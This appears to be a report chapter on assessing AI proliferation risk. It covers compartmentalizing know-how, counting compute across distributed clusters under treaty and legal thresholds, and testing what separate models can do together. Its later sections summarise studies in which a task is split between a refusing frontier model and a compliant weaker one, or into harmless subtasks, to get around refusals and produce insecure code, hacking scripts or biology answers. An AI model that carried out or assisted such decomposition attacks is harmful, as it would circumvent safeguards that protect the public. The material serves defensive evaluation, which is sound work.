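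The central measure is compartmentalization, which means dividing know-how among groups of staff so that few people know all of it. At level 2, staff share only what their colleagues need, as an informal habit. Level 3 adds formal compartments and automatic monitoring of what passes between them, and level 4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys. At level 5, the most sensitive compartments are in physically separate facilities, and nobody works in two of them at once.

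RAND illustrates this with a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's training recipe depends on it. Without compartments, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 3, she gets a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system flags the transfer because it is the first between those two teams. Someone who requested material from many compartments would stand out. Monitoring these requests is similar to the roll-up analysis for nuclear material, because it looks for a person collecting pieces that seem harmless separately.

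RAND expects an attacker's costs at level 5 to rise with the number of compartments. That is plausible if each compartment requires a separate break-in or corrupt insider, but it also assumes that the contents of one reveal little about the others. A good engineer who knows nine steps of a ten-step recipe might work out the tenth, much as retraining can replace a missing layer. Researchers have measured how much work it takes to replace a layer but not a missing step, and RAND does not try to estimate the harm from stealing particular insights.

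The assessor therefore has to judge know-how case by case, as officials do when they decide whether to classify a compilation. For each insight, the assessor can list what else a person would need to use it, then cross out whatever is public, for sale or already in that person's hands. For fine-tuning code that C's engineers wrote for M, the list is chips, data and M itself. C has the chips, and the data may be easy to get. That leaves M, so the links to check are those from C to A and B.

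## Adding up compute clusters

Addition works better for chips than for any other asset on the list, because chips cannot be copied. Adding them requires a common unit, and the total is an upper limit on what the clusters could achieve together, because clusters that share a job usually lose some speed.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The conversion to H100-equivalents uses a fixed factor for each type of chip, just as the formula for uranium and plutonium uses one for each material. An Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and an H100 performs 989 trillion, so an A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100.

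This factor does not account for memory. The table below uses figures from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Memory | Room for a two-terabyte model? |
|---|---|---|---|
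| 17 Google TPU v6e | 15.8 | 544 GB | No |
| 16 Nvidia H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | No |
| 16 Nvidia GH200 | 16 | 2,304 GB | Yes |
| 50 Nvidia A100 | 15.8 | 4,000 GB | Yes |

An assessor who compared only H100-equivalents would rate these four sets of chips as nearly identical, although the A100s have more than seven times as much memory as the TPUs.

The factor also depends on the number format. An H100 performs 8-bit floating-point operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but an A100 does not support the 8-bit format and would have to use 16-bit instead. The 16 H100s would therefore be about twice as fast as the 50 A100s in a training run that could use 8-bit, even though the two sets count as the same amount of compute.

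MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, partly corrects for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 therefore scores the same in 16-bit form (989 × 16 = 15,824) as in 8-bit form (1,978 × 8 = 15,824). But the draft's limit on training runs counts the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts in full. A cluster of H100s training in 8-bit form can reach that limit in half the time estimated from its H100-equivalents.

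H100-equivalents also don't account for the speed of the links between chips, so a thousand chips in one data centre count the same as a thousand such chips spread across a thousand homes. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips in the same machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second and machines in the same data centre exchange tens of gigabytes per second, while internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second. That makes internet connections more than a thousand times slower than the links inside a machine.

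### MIRI's definition of a cluster

The draft treaty requires monitoring of every "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100s' worth of speed or memory. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same location, are connected by links totalling more than 25 gigabits per second, or are used for the same task.

The memory limit is 1,280 GB, which is the total memory of 16 H100s with 80 GB each. Three servers with eight H100s each exceed this limit, so they form a covered cluster if they are in the same building, even if no cable connects them. Two such servers reach the limit but don't exceed it, so they do not form a covered cluster.

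MIRI chose limits that ordinary people would not exceed by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few connections outside data centres reach 25 gigabits per second. The limits also had to be low enough to make it hard to train a large model on several unmonitored clusters. The numbers are best guesses and, according to the draft, would need further study.

The 2025 version of the definition covered only speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that MIRI added the memory limit in April 2026, after Rahman had modelled training runs split across many small clusters.

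Memory matters in such a run because each site normally keeps a complete copy of the AI model. Training also takes much more memory than running a model, since the chips have to hold optimizer data and temporary results as well as weights. In Rahman's model, 1,280 GB is enough to train an AI model with about 91 billion weights, or roughly 14 bytes per weight, compared with two bytes per weight to run it in 16-bit form.

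A small model limits what a developer can get out of a large number of chips. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a run of 10^25 FLOP on 91 billion weights would use about 18 trillion tokens. That is about 200 tokens per weight, roughly ten times the ratio that gives the best model for a given amount of computing. Rahman estimates that the result would be no better than that of a well-balanced run with about half as many operations. (Developers often accept some of this loss on purpose, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.)

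### From speed to training time

Suppose a training run needs F operations and the developer has n clusters with peak speeds S₁, S₂ and so on. The run takes

T = F / [(S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) × u × e]

Here u is utilisation, the share of peak speed that a cluster's chips reach in practice when it works alone. Pooling efficiency, e, is the useful output of the linked clusters divided by the sum of what they could deliver separately. It is 1 if linking them wastes nothing.

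A cluster of exactly 16 H100s has a peak speed of 16 × 989 trillion, or about 1.58 × 10^16, operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40% (Epoch AI assumes 30%), it would run at 6.33 × 10^15 operations per second. It would then need about 158 million seconds, or five years, to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

A hundred such clusters would need 18 days if e were 1, and 37 days if e were 0.5. Even at the lower efficiency, they would finish about 50 times faster than one cluster, so very inefficient pooling can still turn an impractical run into a quick one.

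Utilisation has a similar effect. According to the draft's notes, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the amount above which a training run needs approval. That is true only near peak speed, and at 40% utilisation they would take 18 days.

Five years is too long for a useful training run because someone who started later with better chips and methods would finish sooner. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI to estimate that the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months at recent rates of progress and investment. If a treaty slowed progress as much as he assumes, the limit would be 740 days, or about two years.

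With 8-bit numbers, a single cluster of 16 H100s could finish in about 2.5 years, which is still too slow. Two clusters working together could finish in about 575 days, assuming Rahman's pooling efficiency of 0.80 for two sites. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents therefore works only if clusters that train together count as one.

### What training across sites loses

In the usual method of training with several copies of a model, each copy processes different text and computes how its weights should change. The copies then exchange these changes and apply the average before the next step. On a fast network this takes little time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights in this way over ordinary home connections of 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years, because there would be about 235,000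 exchanges, each lasting eight days.

A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites by having them exchange updates less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, perhaps 500, before the sites average the results. Engineers can also compress what they send, and send one part of the model while the chips keep working on the rest.

The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman compares training to descending through a landscape where lower ground means a better model. If two copies go down parallel valleys, their average may be on the hill between them. Some of the work at each site is then wasted, even though every chip was running the whole time.

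Pooling efficiency accounts for two kinds of loss: time chips waste waiting for data, and operations that teach the model less than they should. Many published figures measure only one of these.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the first kind in a real run. They trained a 12-billion-weight model at eight sites across the United States without arranging extra bandwidth. Each step took about as long as with all the chips in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower, although the team admits that the comparison is somewhat contrived, since nobody would plan a large run on such links.

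To check for the second kind of loss, the team trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights on eight separate groups of chips. The models did about as well on standard tests as models trained in the ordinary way.

In a harder test, Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research opened a training run to the public. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer chips and internet connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, and the model ended up almost as good as one trained conventionally. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. Pluralis reported this figure itself, and part of the gap may come from the consumer chips rather than the links between them.

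At six operations per weight for each token, this run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a fortieth of the draft treaty's limit.

At the other extreme, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP at 23 data centres in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. The chips would take about five seconds to process each batch of text. With enough fibre, the sites could exchange their results in less than a quarter of a second, so the run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

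Rahman's model covers a less favourable case, in which many clusters of about 16 H100-equivalents communicate at 100 megabits per second. He multiplies together separate penalties for infrequent exchanges, compression and averaging many copies. The penalty for infrequent exchanges is 2% to 10%, and the penalty for compression is about 1%. The penalty for averaging is usually by far the largest, and it grows with the number of copies.

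| Estimate | Sites and links | Pooling efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 8 sites, existing long-distance links | About 1, for speed only | Measured |
| Avraham and colleagues | 330 machines, internet | 0.63 | Measured by the developer |
| Epoch AI | 23 data centres, dedicated fibre | At least 0.95 | Modelled |
| Epoch AI | 8 nodes, infrequent exchanges | 0.67 | Earlier experiments |
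| Epoch AI | 10,000 nodes, infrequent exchanges | 0.17 | Extrapolated |
| Rahman | 2 small clusters, internet | 0.80 | Modelled |
| Rahman | 34 small clusters, internet | 0.37 | Modelled |
| Rahman | 625 small clusters, internet | 0.15 | Modelled |

Epoch AI concludes from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing, whereas Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss with eight groups. Their newer method may be better, but test scores are an imprecise measure, and a model can need noticeably more computing to reach a given level without a clear difference in scores. In Douillard and colleagues' tests on a model with 2 billion weights, the ordinary method was slightly ahead after a short run and slightly behind after a long one.

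Rahman's figures for large numbers of sites are the least certain. He fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then extended them to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. He considers his extrapolations mostly pessimistic, and cites a real 72-billion-weight run that did better than his model predicted. But he also assumes that developers never run out of good training text and that every site finishes its share on time.

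Adding sites helps even at these low efficiencies. In Rahman's model, 34 clusters do the work of about 13, and 625 do the work of about 95. For the hundred clusters in the earlier example, his efficiency figure for 101 sites (0.26) gives a training time of 71 days. Extending Epoch AI's estimate to a hundred sites gives an efficiency of about 0.41 and a training time of 45 days. Both times are much longer than the 18 days needed at perfect efficiency, but far shorter than the five years one cluster would need.

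An assessor who doesn't know the pooling efficiency can set e to 1 and treat the sum of the speeds as an upper limit. Overestimating the danger is safer than ignoring the links. For the cases in the table, the true figure is probably within a factor of seven of that limit.

Separate groups of chips can have one advantage over a single cluster running in step, where one failure stops every chip. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, Douillard and colleagues found that a single group spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for eight independent groups. They assumed that each chip fails once a year. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, there was one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or one per chip every 5.7 years, so the advantage would probably be smaller in practice.

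### Can thresholds keep up?

The 25-gigabit test in the draft treaty is based on the assumption that clusters need fast links to train together, which is no longer a safe assumption. Douillard and colleagues simulated training a model with 5 billion weights. In one of their simulations, ordinary training needed 104 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 90% of the time, while their method needed 1.7, or 0.43 with compression. Larger models need more bandwidth, but a link well below 25 gigabits per second is no evidence that two clusters are separate.

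The draft's third condition still covers slow links, since chips that work together count as one set however they are connected. But that condition depends on what the chips are doing, which an inspector cannot determine from an equipment list. MIRI acknowledges that its original draft already prohibited training on small linked clusters, and that the weakness was enforcement.

The memory limit deters such runs but does not prevent them, and Rahman rates it as only moderately effective. He estimates that it would reduce the largest model each unregistered cluster could train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A developer would then need about five times as many clusters to train an equally good model. Rahman estimates that the cost would rise by roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, while MIRI's earlier summary of the research says that the cost nearly doubles.

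He rates a chip registry more highly, at least against private groups. Owners would have to report every chip they hold, transfer or scrap, and newer chips could prove roughly where they are. A registry would largely remove the need to decide which chips form a cluster, because a regulator could add up all of one owner's chips. Its main weakness is that most chips already in use lack the technology to prove their location, and some will keep working for years.

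The most common objection to the memory limit will probably be that it burdens people who are doing nothing dangerous. Rahman replies that a workstation with four to eight chips would stay well below it, as would a standard server with 640 GB. That was true of H100s, but newer chips are faster and have more memory. By his figures, each chip in Nvidia's GB200 system has 192 GB of memory and performs 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. Eight of them have 1,536 GB and count as about 18 H100-equivalents, so they exceed both limits. A fixed threshold will catch smaller and smaller groups of chips as the technology improves. The draft would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the size of a covered cluster immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it.

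A different objection, from Epoch AI, is that people who train models over the internet may never gather enough chips to matter. In December 2025 it estimated that their largest runs had taken about a thousandth of the computing used for the largest models at the time. The biggest active network was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. Computing for internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. The gap would close in five and a half years if both trends continued, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. The largest volunteer computing project in history, Folding@home, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak, roughly enough to train GPT-4.

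This is a good reason not to expect volunteers to train a frontier model soon. It applies much less to a company or government that already owns the chips and has only split them between sites. The estimates above suggest that such an owner may lose very little efficiency if the links are good. Cost is a better reason to doubt that many would choose slow links. Rahman estimates that training over 100-megabit connections costs about three times as much as training in one place, so a developer with a free choice would build one large cluster.

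### Running copies of a finished model

Running many copies of a model is easier to spread across sites than training one. Each copy answers its own requests and doesn't have to exchange anything with the others, so a slow link between two sites doesn't affect either one.

Suppose that each copy of a model needs k chips. Then

copies = available chips ÷ k

A two-terabyte model such as M needs at least 25 H100s, because each chip has 80 GB of memory. The 2,000 chips at Site C could therefore hold at most 80 copies, and fewer in practice because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Two sites with 2,000 chips each could hold at most 160 copies, the same as one site with 4,000 chips.

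Adding up chips can still overstate how many copies of a model the owner can run when sites are small. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s have 1,600 chips, which could hold 64 copies of M if they were all in one place. But none of the clusters has enough memory for even one copy. If the owner compressed M to one terabyte, each copy would need 13 chips, so every cluster could run one. That would make a hundred copies, compared with 123 if the chips were together. The assessor should therefore round down to whole copies at each site before adding, unless the owner can split a copy across sites and accept the delay.

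Some training also consists largely of running copies of the model. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task is independent and can come from a version of the model that is a few updates old, so distant sites don't need to wait for each other. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a project in which more than 800 nodes contributed attempts for further training of a model with 32 billion weights. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training nodes used. A developer could therefore keep pretraining at one site and still move much of its later training to others.

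The formula for copies assumes that the owner of the chips has the weights. To include this, let w be 1 if the weights are available at the chips and 0 if they aren't:

copies = w × (available chips ÷ k)

Site C has 2,000 chips, enough to run 80 copies of M, but it doesn't have the weights, so it can't run any. Site B has the weights but no chips, so it can't run any either. Together they can run 80 copies.

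Adding separate scores for B and C would give 0 + 0 = 0 instead of 80. Because the score is the product of weights and chips, the assessor has to establish which chips each set of weights can reach before calculating any scores.

Multiplication also explains why a second copy of the weights at C would add nothing, since w is already 1, while another 2,000 chips would double the number of running copies. A thief is limited by the number of chips they can own or rent. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and that the largest data centres held about 300,000 each. A thief who rented 1% of the world's total would have about 157,000, far more than the fictional developer has at all its sites.

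Chips without weights are harmless in this sense only for a limited time, because their owner can use them to train a model. At 40% utilisation, the 2,000 H100s at C could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, so an owner with suitable data and skills could train a model with that much compute without stealing anything. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take four years, so C's owner would gain far more from stealing a model trained on that scale. The assessor can use the training-time formula to estimate how long the chips' owner would need to train a model equivalent to a given set of weights, and treat w as 0 only for that period.

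### What the laws count

Laws on AI computing set limits on two kinds of total. One is the number of operations used to train a single model, and the other is the number of operations per second that a cluster of chips could perform, whatever its owner uses it for.

The table compares the main examples. Rahman summarises most of these thresholds in his paper.

| Rule | What counts towards the total | Threshold | Do separate sites count together? |
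|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, training | Operations in a training run | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Yes |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | Peak speed of machines in one data centre | 10^20 per second | No |
| EU AI Act | Cumulative operations used to train a model | 10^25 | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Operations used to train a model | 10^26 | Yes |
| MIRI's draft, training | Operations in a training run | 10^24 | Yes |
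| MIRI's draft, clusters | Speed or memory of a set of chips | 16 H100s' worth | If fast links join them or they work together |

The American order was in force from October 2023 to January 2025 and required developers to report large training runs and clusters to the government. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above its threshold. SB 53 requires developers above its threshold to publish information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. MIRI's draft is a proposal, but unlike the laws it would prohibit training runs above its limit.

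Limits on training runs work well when a run is split across several sites. If a developer performs 6 × 10^24 operations at one site and 6 × 10^24 at another to train the same model, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The regulator needs an accurate count from every site, since a regulator who saw the records of only one would conclude that the run was below the threshold. It does not need to know how fast the link between the sites was or whether they shared a building.

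Poor pooling efficiency makes these limits slightly stricter for a run across several sites. If half the operations are wasted because the copies of the model drift apart, the developer needs 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 5 × 10^24 in one place, and the law counts all 10^25. Time that chips spend waiting doesn't make the limits stricter, because idle chips perform no operations.

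Limits on clusters depend much more on how a cluster is defined. The order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 101,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 6,300 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Suppose two data centres with 60,000 H100s each trained a model together over dedicated fibre. Together they would exceed the threshold, but neither would alone, so the order's test for clusters would have missed them. A rule that the US Commerce Department later proposed under the order grouped machines connected by links faster than 300 gigabits per second. That test could have caught the pair if their fibre was fast enough, but not if they used a training method that needs less bandwidth.

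The limits on training runs don't apply to copies of a finished model. If the fictional developer loaded M from Site B onto the chips at Site C, it could run 80 copies without adding to its total training compute under the EU and Californian thresholds. MIRI's limit on clusters would at least cover the chips at C, because it applies whether they are training a model or running one.

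## Testing what separate models can do together

Someone with several different models may be able to complete tasks that none of the models would complete alone. Adding up chips does not measure this, because it shows only how many copies of a model the chips' owner could run.

Developers usually test models for dangerous abilities one at a time. A model can pass because it refuses to help with harmful tasks, or because it isn't good enough at them. Someone with one model of each kind might get the skill from the first and the willingness from the second.

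### Models that are safe only when alone

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) ran what seems to be the first systematic test of this idea in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They paired a capable frontier model, which normally refused harmful requests, with a weaker model that normally complied. The frontier model did only the harmless parts of each task, so nobody had to break its safeguards.

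In the largest experiment, the researchers tried to produce working computer code with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, making 300 cases. They also gave each model the whole job alone, sometimes in one step and sometimes in parts, to check whether any gain came from combining models or only from dividing up the task.

| Weaker model | Best success rate alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
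|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus, the strongest frontier model in the experiment, never succeeded alone.

Someone with two models could try both and keep whichever answer works. The success rate would then be at most the sum of the two separate rates, which is 3.3% for Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus. Used together, they reached 42.7%, so the models must have contributed different things to the same answer. The result for Mixtral is much weaker, since its gain of 6 percentage points could partly be chance, and it did slightly worse with Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller frontier model, than it did alone.

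Jones and colleagues tried three other tasks. For explicit images of people in unrealistic settings, neither of two image generators succeeded more than 2% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 30% of the time. For 130 hacking scripts, Mixtral succeeded 11% of the time alone, Claude 3 Opus 1.5%, and the two together 22%. For tweets meant to turn readers against a politician, the gain from combining models was 5% with one reader and 33% when the tweets had to influence two readers at once.

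These experiments have limits. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 both judged the answers and played the readers of the tweets. The researchers did not try very hard to get the frontier models to comply directly, so a determined attacker might sometimes do as well with one model. They also combined models in fairly simple ways and regard their results as a lower bound. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to current ones.

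### How much does the stronger model add?

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured the "uplift" that a strong model gives to someone who already has a weak one:

uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

Many existing tests can't measure what separate models can do together, because either the weak model can already do the task or the strong model doesn't refuse it. The researchers therefore generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that weak models got wrong, that safety-trained models refused and that other strong models agreed on. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

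The table shows results for the biology questions. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the right-hand column shows results from the better of two methods for dividing up the questions.

| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct in combination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

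Dividing up the questions helped most with the models that refused most often. GPT-5 answered almost none of the original questions but 48% of the smaller ones derived from them. When a strong model was willing to answer directly, dividing up the question made its results worse. Combining models therefore seems to help mainly by getting around refusals.

The difference between the columns overstates the uplift, because the questions were multiple-choice and the weak model scored about as well as random guessing. If each question had four possible answers, guessing would give 25%, and the uplift from GPT-5 would be about 26 percentage points, not 49. The researchers also deliberately kept questions that weak models failed, so the average harmful question would probably show less uplift. They took agreement among strong models as a sign that an answer was correct.

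These results suggest that the fictional developer should test for theft and misuse separately. A thief who has M's weights can train it not to refuse, and then has little need for a second model to get around refusals, so to assess theft the developer should test a version of M without refusals. To assess misuse by staff or customers who can only send requests to M, it should test the normal version together with a weaker, compliant model.

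This kind of misuse is hard to detect by looking at requests one at a time. Brown and colleagues scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A standard detector scored 0.60 on these requests. A larger one scored 0.71, and 0.86 when it could examine a user's history, although an attacker could still make it much less reliable. The developer could read the logs for M and for C's open-weight model together, but it has no logs from copies of that model that other people run.

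### Evidence from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on models released in 2026. The closest tests combine "skills", packages of instructions and code that give an AI agent extra abilities. These tests add the skills to one model instead of combining several models.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested pairs of skills in 150 cases. With only one of the two skills, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on every model. With both skills and neutral instructions, they succeeded 92% of the time on DeepSeek-V4, 48% on GPT-5.5, 4% on GPT-5.4 and 1% on Claude Opus 4.6. A pair that is harmless with one model may be dangerous with another, and the newer GPT model was much more vulnerable than the older one. A developer should repeat joint tests whenever it replaces a model, even if nothing else changes.

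*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives an idea of the work involved. It automatically screened all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 skills, each of which had passed alone. The screening flagged 47,075 pairs, but a human-audited check of a sample found that only about 18% of the matches were real risks. In a further test of some flagged pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out at least part of the harmful sequence in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

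Two theoretical papers explain why better tests of individual agents can't solve the problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a proof about lists of approved agents. A simple example can illustrate it. Suppose A1 and B1 each hold half of one dangerous recipe, and A2 and B2 each hold half of another. A1 and B2 are harmless together, as are A2 and B1, so all four go on the list. But the list now includes A1 and B1, which together hold a complete recipe.

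*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a related proof for dangers that require two abilities at once. A diagram in which each arrow leads from one ability to one result cannot represent such a danger, because neither ability leads to it alone. Both proofs show that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, but not how often this happens, so developers still have to test.

### Groups that do worse than one agent

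Combining models does not always increase what they can do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups in 260 configurations, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Each group had the same computing budget as the single agent.

On financial analysis, groups with a coordinator raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 81%. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, groups whose members worked independently lowered the average from 57% to 17%, a relative loss of 70%. Across all the tasks and types of group, the average change was −0.3%.

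The researchers attribute the difference to how easily each task can be divided. One agent can read company filings while another reads the news, but each step in the Minecraft task depends on the one before. Groups also tended to help little once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. In a small additional trial, teams of different models under a coordinator did worse on average than teams of only the stronger model.

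Other studies also suggest that adding agents does not always improve results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents did at least as well as groups on questions requiring several steps of reasoning when both were allowed the same amount of reasoning text. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy on logic problems fell by 27% when the number of agents using Llama 3.1 70B rose from one to eight.

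But some groups do far better than one agent. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a searchable store of shared messages, so that no agent had to read everything. The agents looked for contradictions planted in software documentation. One agent using Claude-5-Sonnet found 10.6% of them, and eight found 57.5%. On an easier version with a much smaller model, sixteen agents found 29%, while two older ways of organising a group never found more than 7% with any number of agents.

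These results conflict less than they appear to, because Kim and colleagues held total computing fixed, while the larger groups in Qi and colleagues' experiments used more. Agents that never communicated also improved as their number grew, though by less, so part of the gain came from making more attempts.

An equal budget is the right condition for testing whether organising agents into a group helps in itself. But someone who takes over a second site gains more chips, so the useful comparison in that case is between the full capacity of one site and the full capacity of both. The average of −0.3%, measured with equal budgets, is therefore not evidence that pooling sites is harmless. An assessor should also try more than one way of organising the group, because testing only a badly organised group could hide a real danger.

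### A joint test in five steps

No established procedure for joint testing seems to exist. The following one is derived from the experiments above:

1. Choose an actor and a harmful task that they might attempt.
2. Test each model alone on that task.
3. Test combinations of models that the actor could use.
4. Add the tools and computing power that the actor would have.
5. Repeat the task with only what is already public, and compare the results.

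Almost every other choice in designing the test depends on who is using the models. A customer can send requests to M, the cluster administrator can run it on any number of chips at A and C, and a thief can retrain it. For each actor, the developer needs a task with a clear test of success, preferably a safe substitute for the real one, such as attacking an isolated practice network instead of a hospital's.

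*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways to test for misuse. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they don't capture the back and forth of a real attempt. Experts can also try to misuse the models. The third method is a human trial, in which some participants get access to a model and a control group does not. All three could work for combinations of models, although human trials would become expensive if there were many combinations to test.

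At the second step, the developer should not treat a low success rate as zero. If a model fails all 50 tasks in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. If it fails all 300 tasks in a larger test, the upper limit is about 1%.

For the fourth step, the developer can run the test once with the same amount of compute for every combination and again with all the compute the actor could use. The first run helps show what each model contributes. The second gives the figure needed for the risk assessment, including any gain from running many copies.

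### Why C's open-weight model belongs in the test

C's copy of the open-weight model adds little risk by itself, but anyone who gets access to M can also use that public model. The developer therefore has to include it on both sides of the comparison:

what M adds = success rate with M, the public model and tools − success rate with the public model and tools

Claude 3 Opus had a success rate of 0% alone, and the open-weight model Mistral 7B had 24.3%. Together they reached 49.7%, so Claude added about 25 percentage points. Testing Claude alone would have missed this contribution, and attributing the full 49.7% to Claude would have overstated it.

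The developer should also test the public model in its most dangerous realistic form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing open-weight models after malicious fine-tuning. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users can easily disable external safeguards on these models, and further training can bring out harmful abilities even in models that seem fairly safe. Nobody can recall or centrally monitor the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a fix works only if those who build on the model choose to adopt it.

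If C's engineers have privately fine-tuned their copy, that version is not public and should count as a separate model. The original remains the baseline.

The baseline also changes over time. The *Singapore Consensus* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best private ones. As an invented example, suppose a public model's success rate on some task rises from 10% to 40% when used alone, and from 50% to 60% when used with M. M's contribution falls from 40 points to 20, even though an attacker with both models is now more dangerous. The developer needs to report the combined success rate as well as M's contribution, and to repeat the test when an important new public model appears.

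### Choosing among 1,023 combinations

A set of n models has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, counting each model on its own. If the developer has M, a fine-tuned version of M and C's open-weight model, there are seven combinations: three single models, three pairs and all three together. Ten models have 1,023 combinations, including 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

If each combination of ten models attempted 50 tasks five times, testing the 45 pairs would take 11,250 runs, and testing all 1,023 combinations would take 255,750. Neither total accounts for the different roles that models can have in a group. In one test by Kim and colleagues using Anthropic models, a group in which a weaker model directed stronger ones succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% when all the models were strong.

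The developer can first rule out combinations that no actor could assemble. Suppose the link tests described earlier show that one administrator can reach six of the ten models, another can reach the other four, and nobody can reach both groups. The number of combinations falls to 63 + 15 = 78. (Public models belong in both groups.)

It makes sense to start with models that have different strengths and weaknesses, such as a capable model that refuses and a weak one that complies. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two different agents matched or outperformed 16 identical ones. But not every added model helps much. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), ten models tried 157 robot-planning tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 126, two other models solved another 14 between them, and the remaining seven added only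 two more.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found a similarly small gain on 615 business questions. The best of three models scored 88.4%, and taking the best of the three answers to each question would have raised this to 92.8%. A developer can easily get results like these by comparing existing scores. But this comparison misses cases where models together produce something that none could produce alone, so a small gain doesn't justify skipping tests of a pair in which one model refuses and the other lacks skill.

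Evidence from software engineering also supports testing pairs first. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, most software failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. NIST has never seen a failure that involved more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which testing all pairs could find between 50% and 97% of faults. Testing only pairs could therefore miss many faults, and nobody seems to have collected comparable data for combinations of AI models.

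Some dangers appear only when three or more sites or models are combined. Suppose B holds an encrypted copy of M, A holds the key and C holds the chips. The three sites can run M together, but no two of them can. The same could happen with models if one finds a weakness in a computer system, another writes code to exploit it and a third operates the system afterwards.

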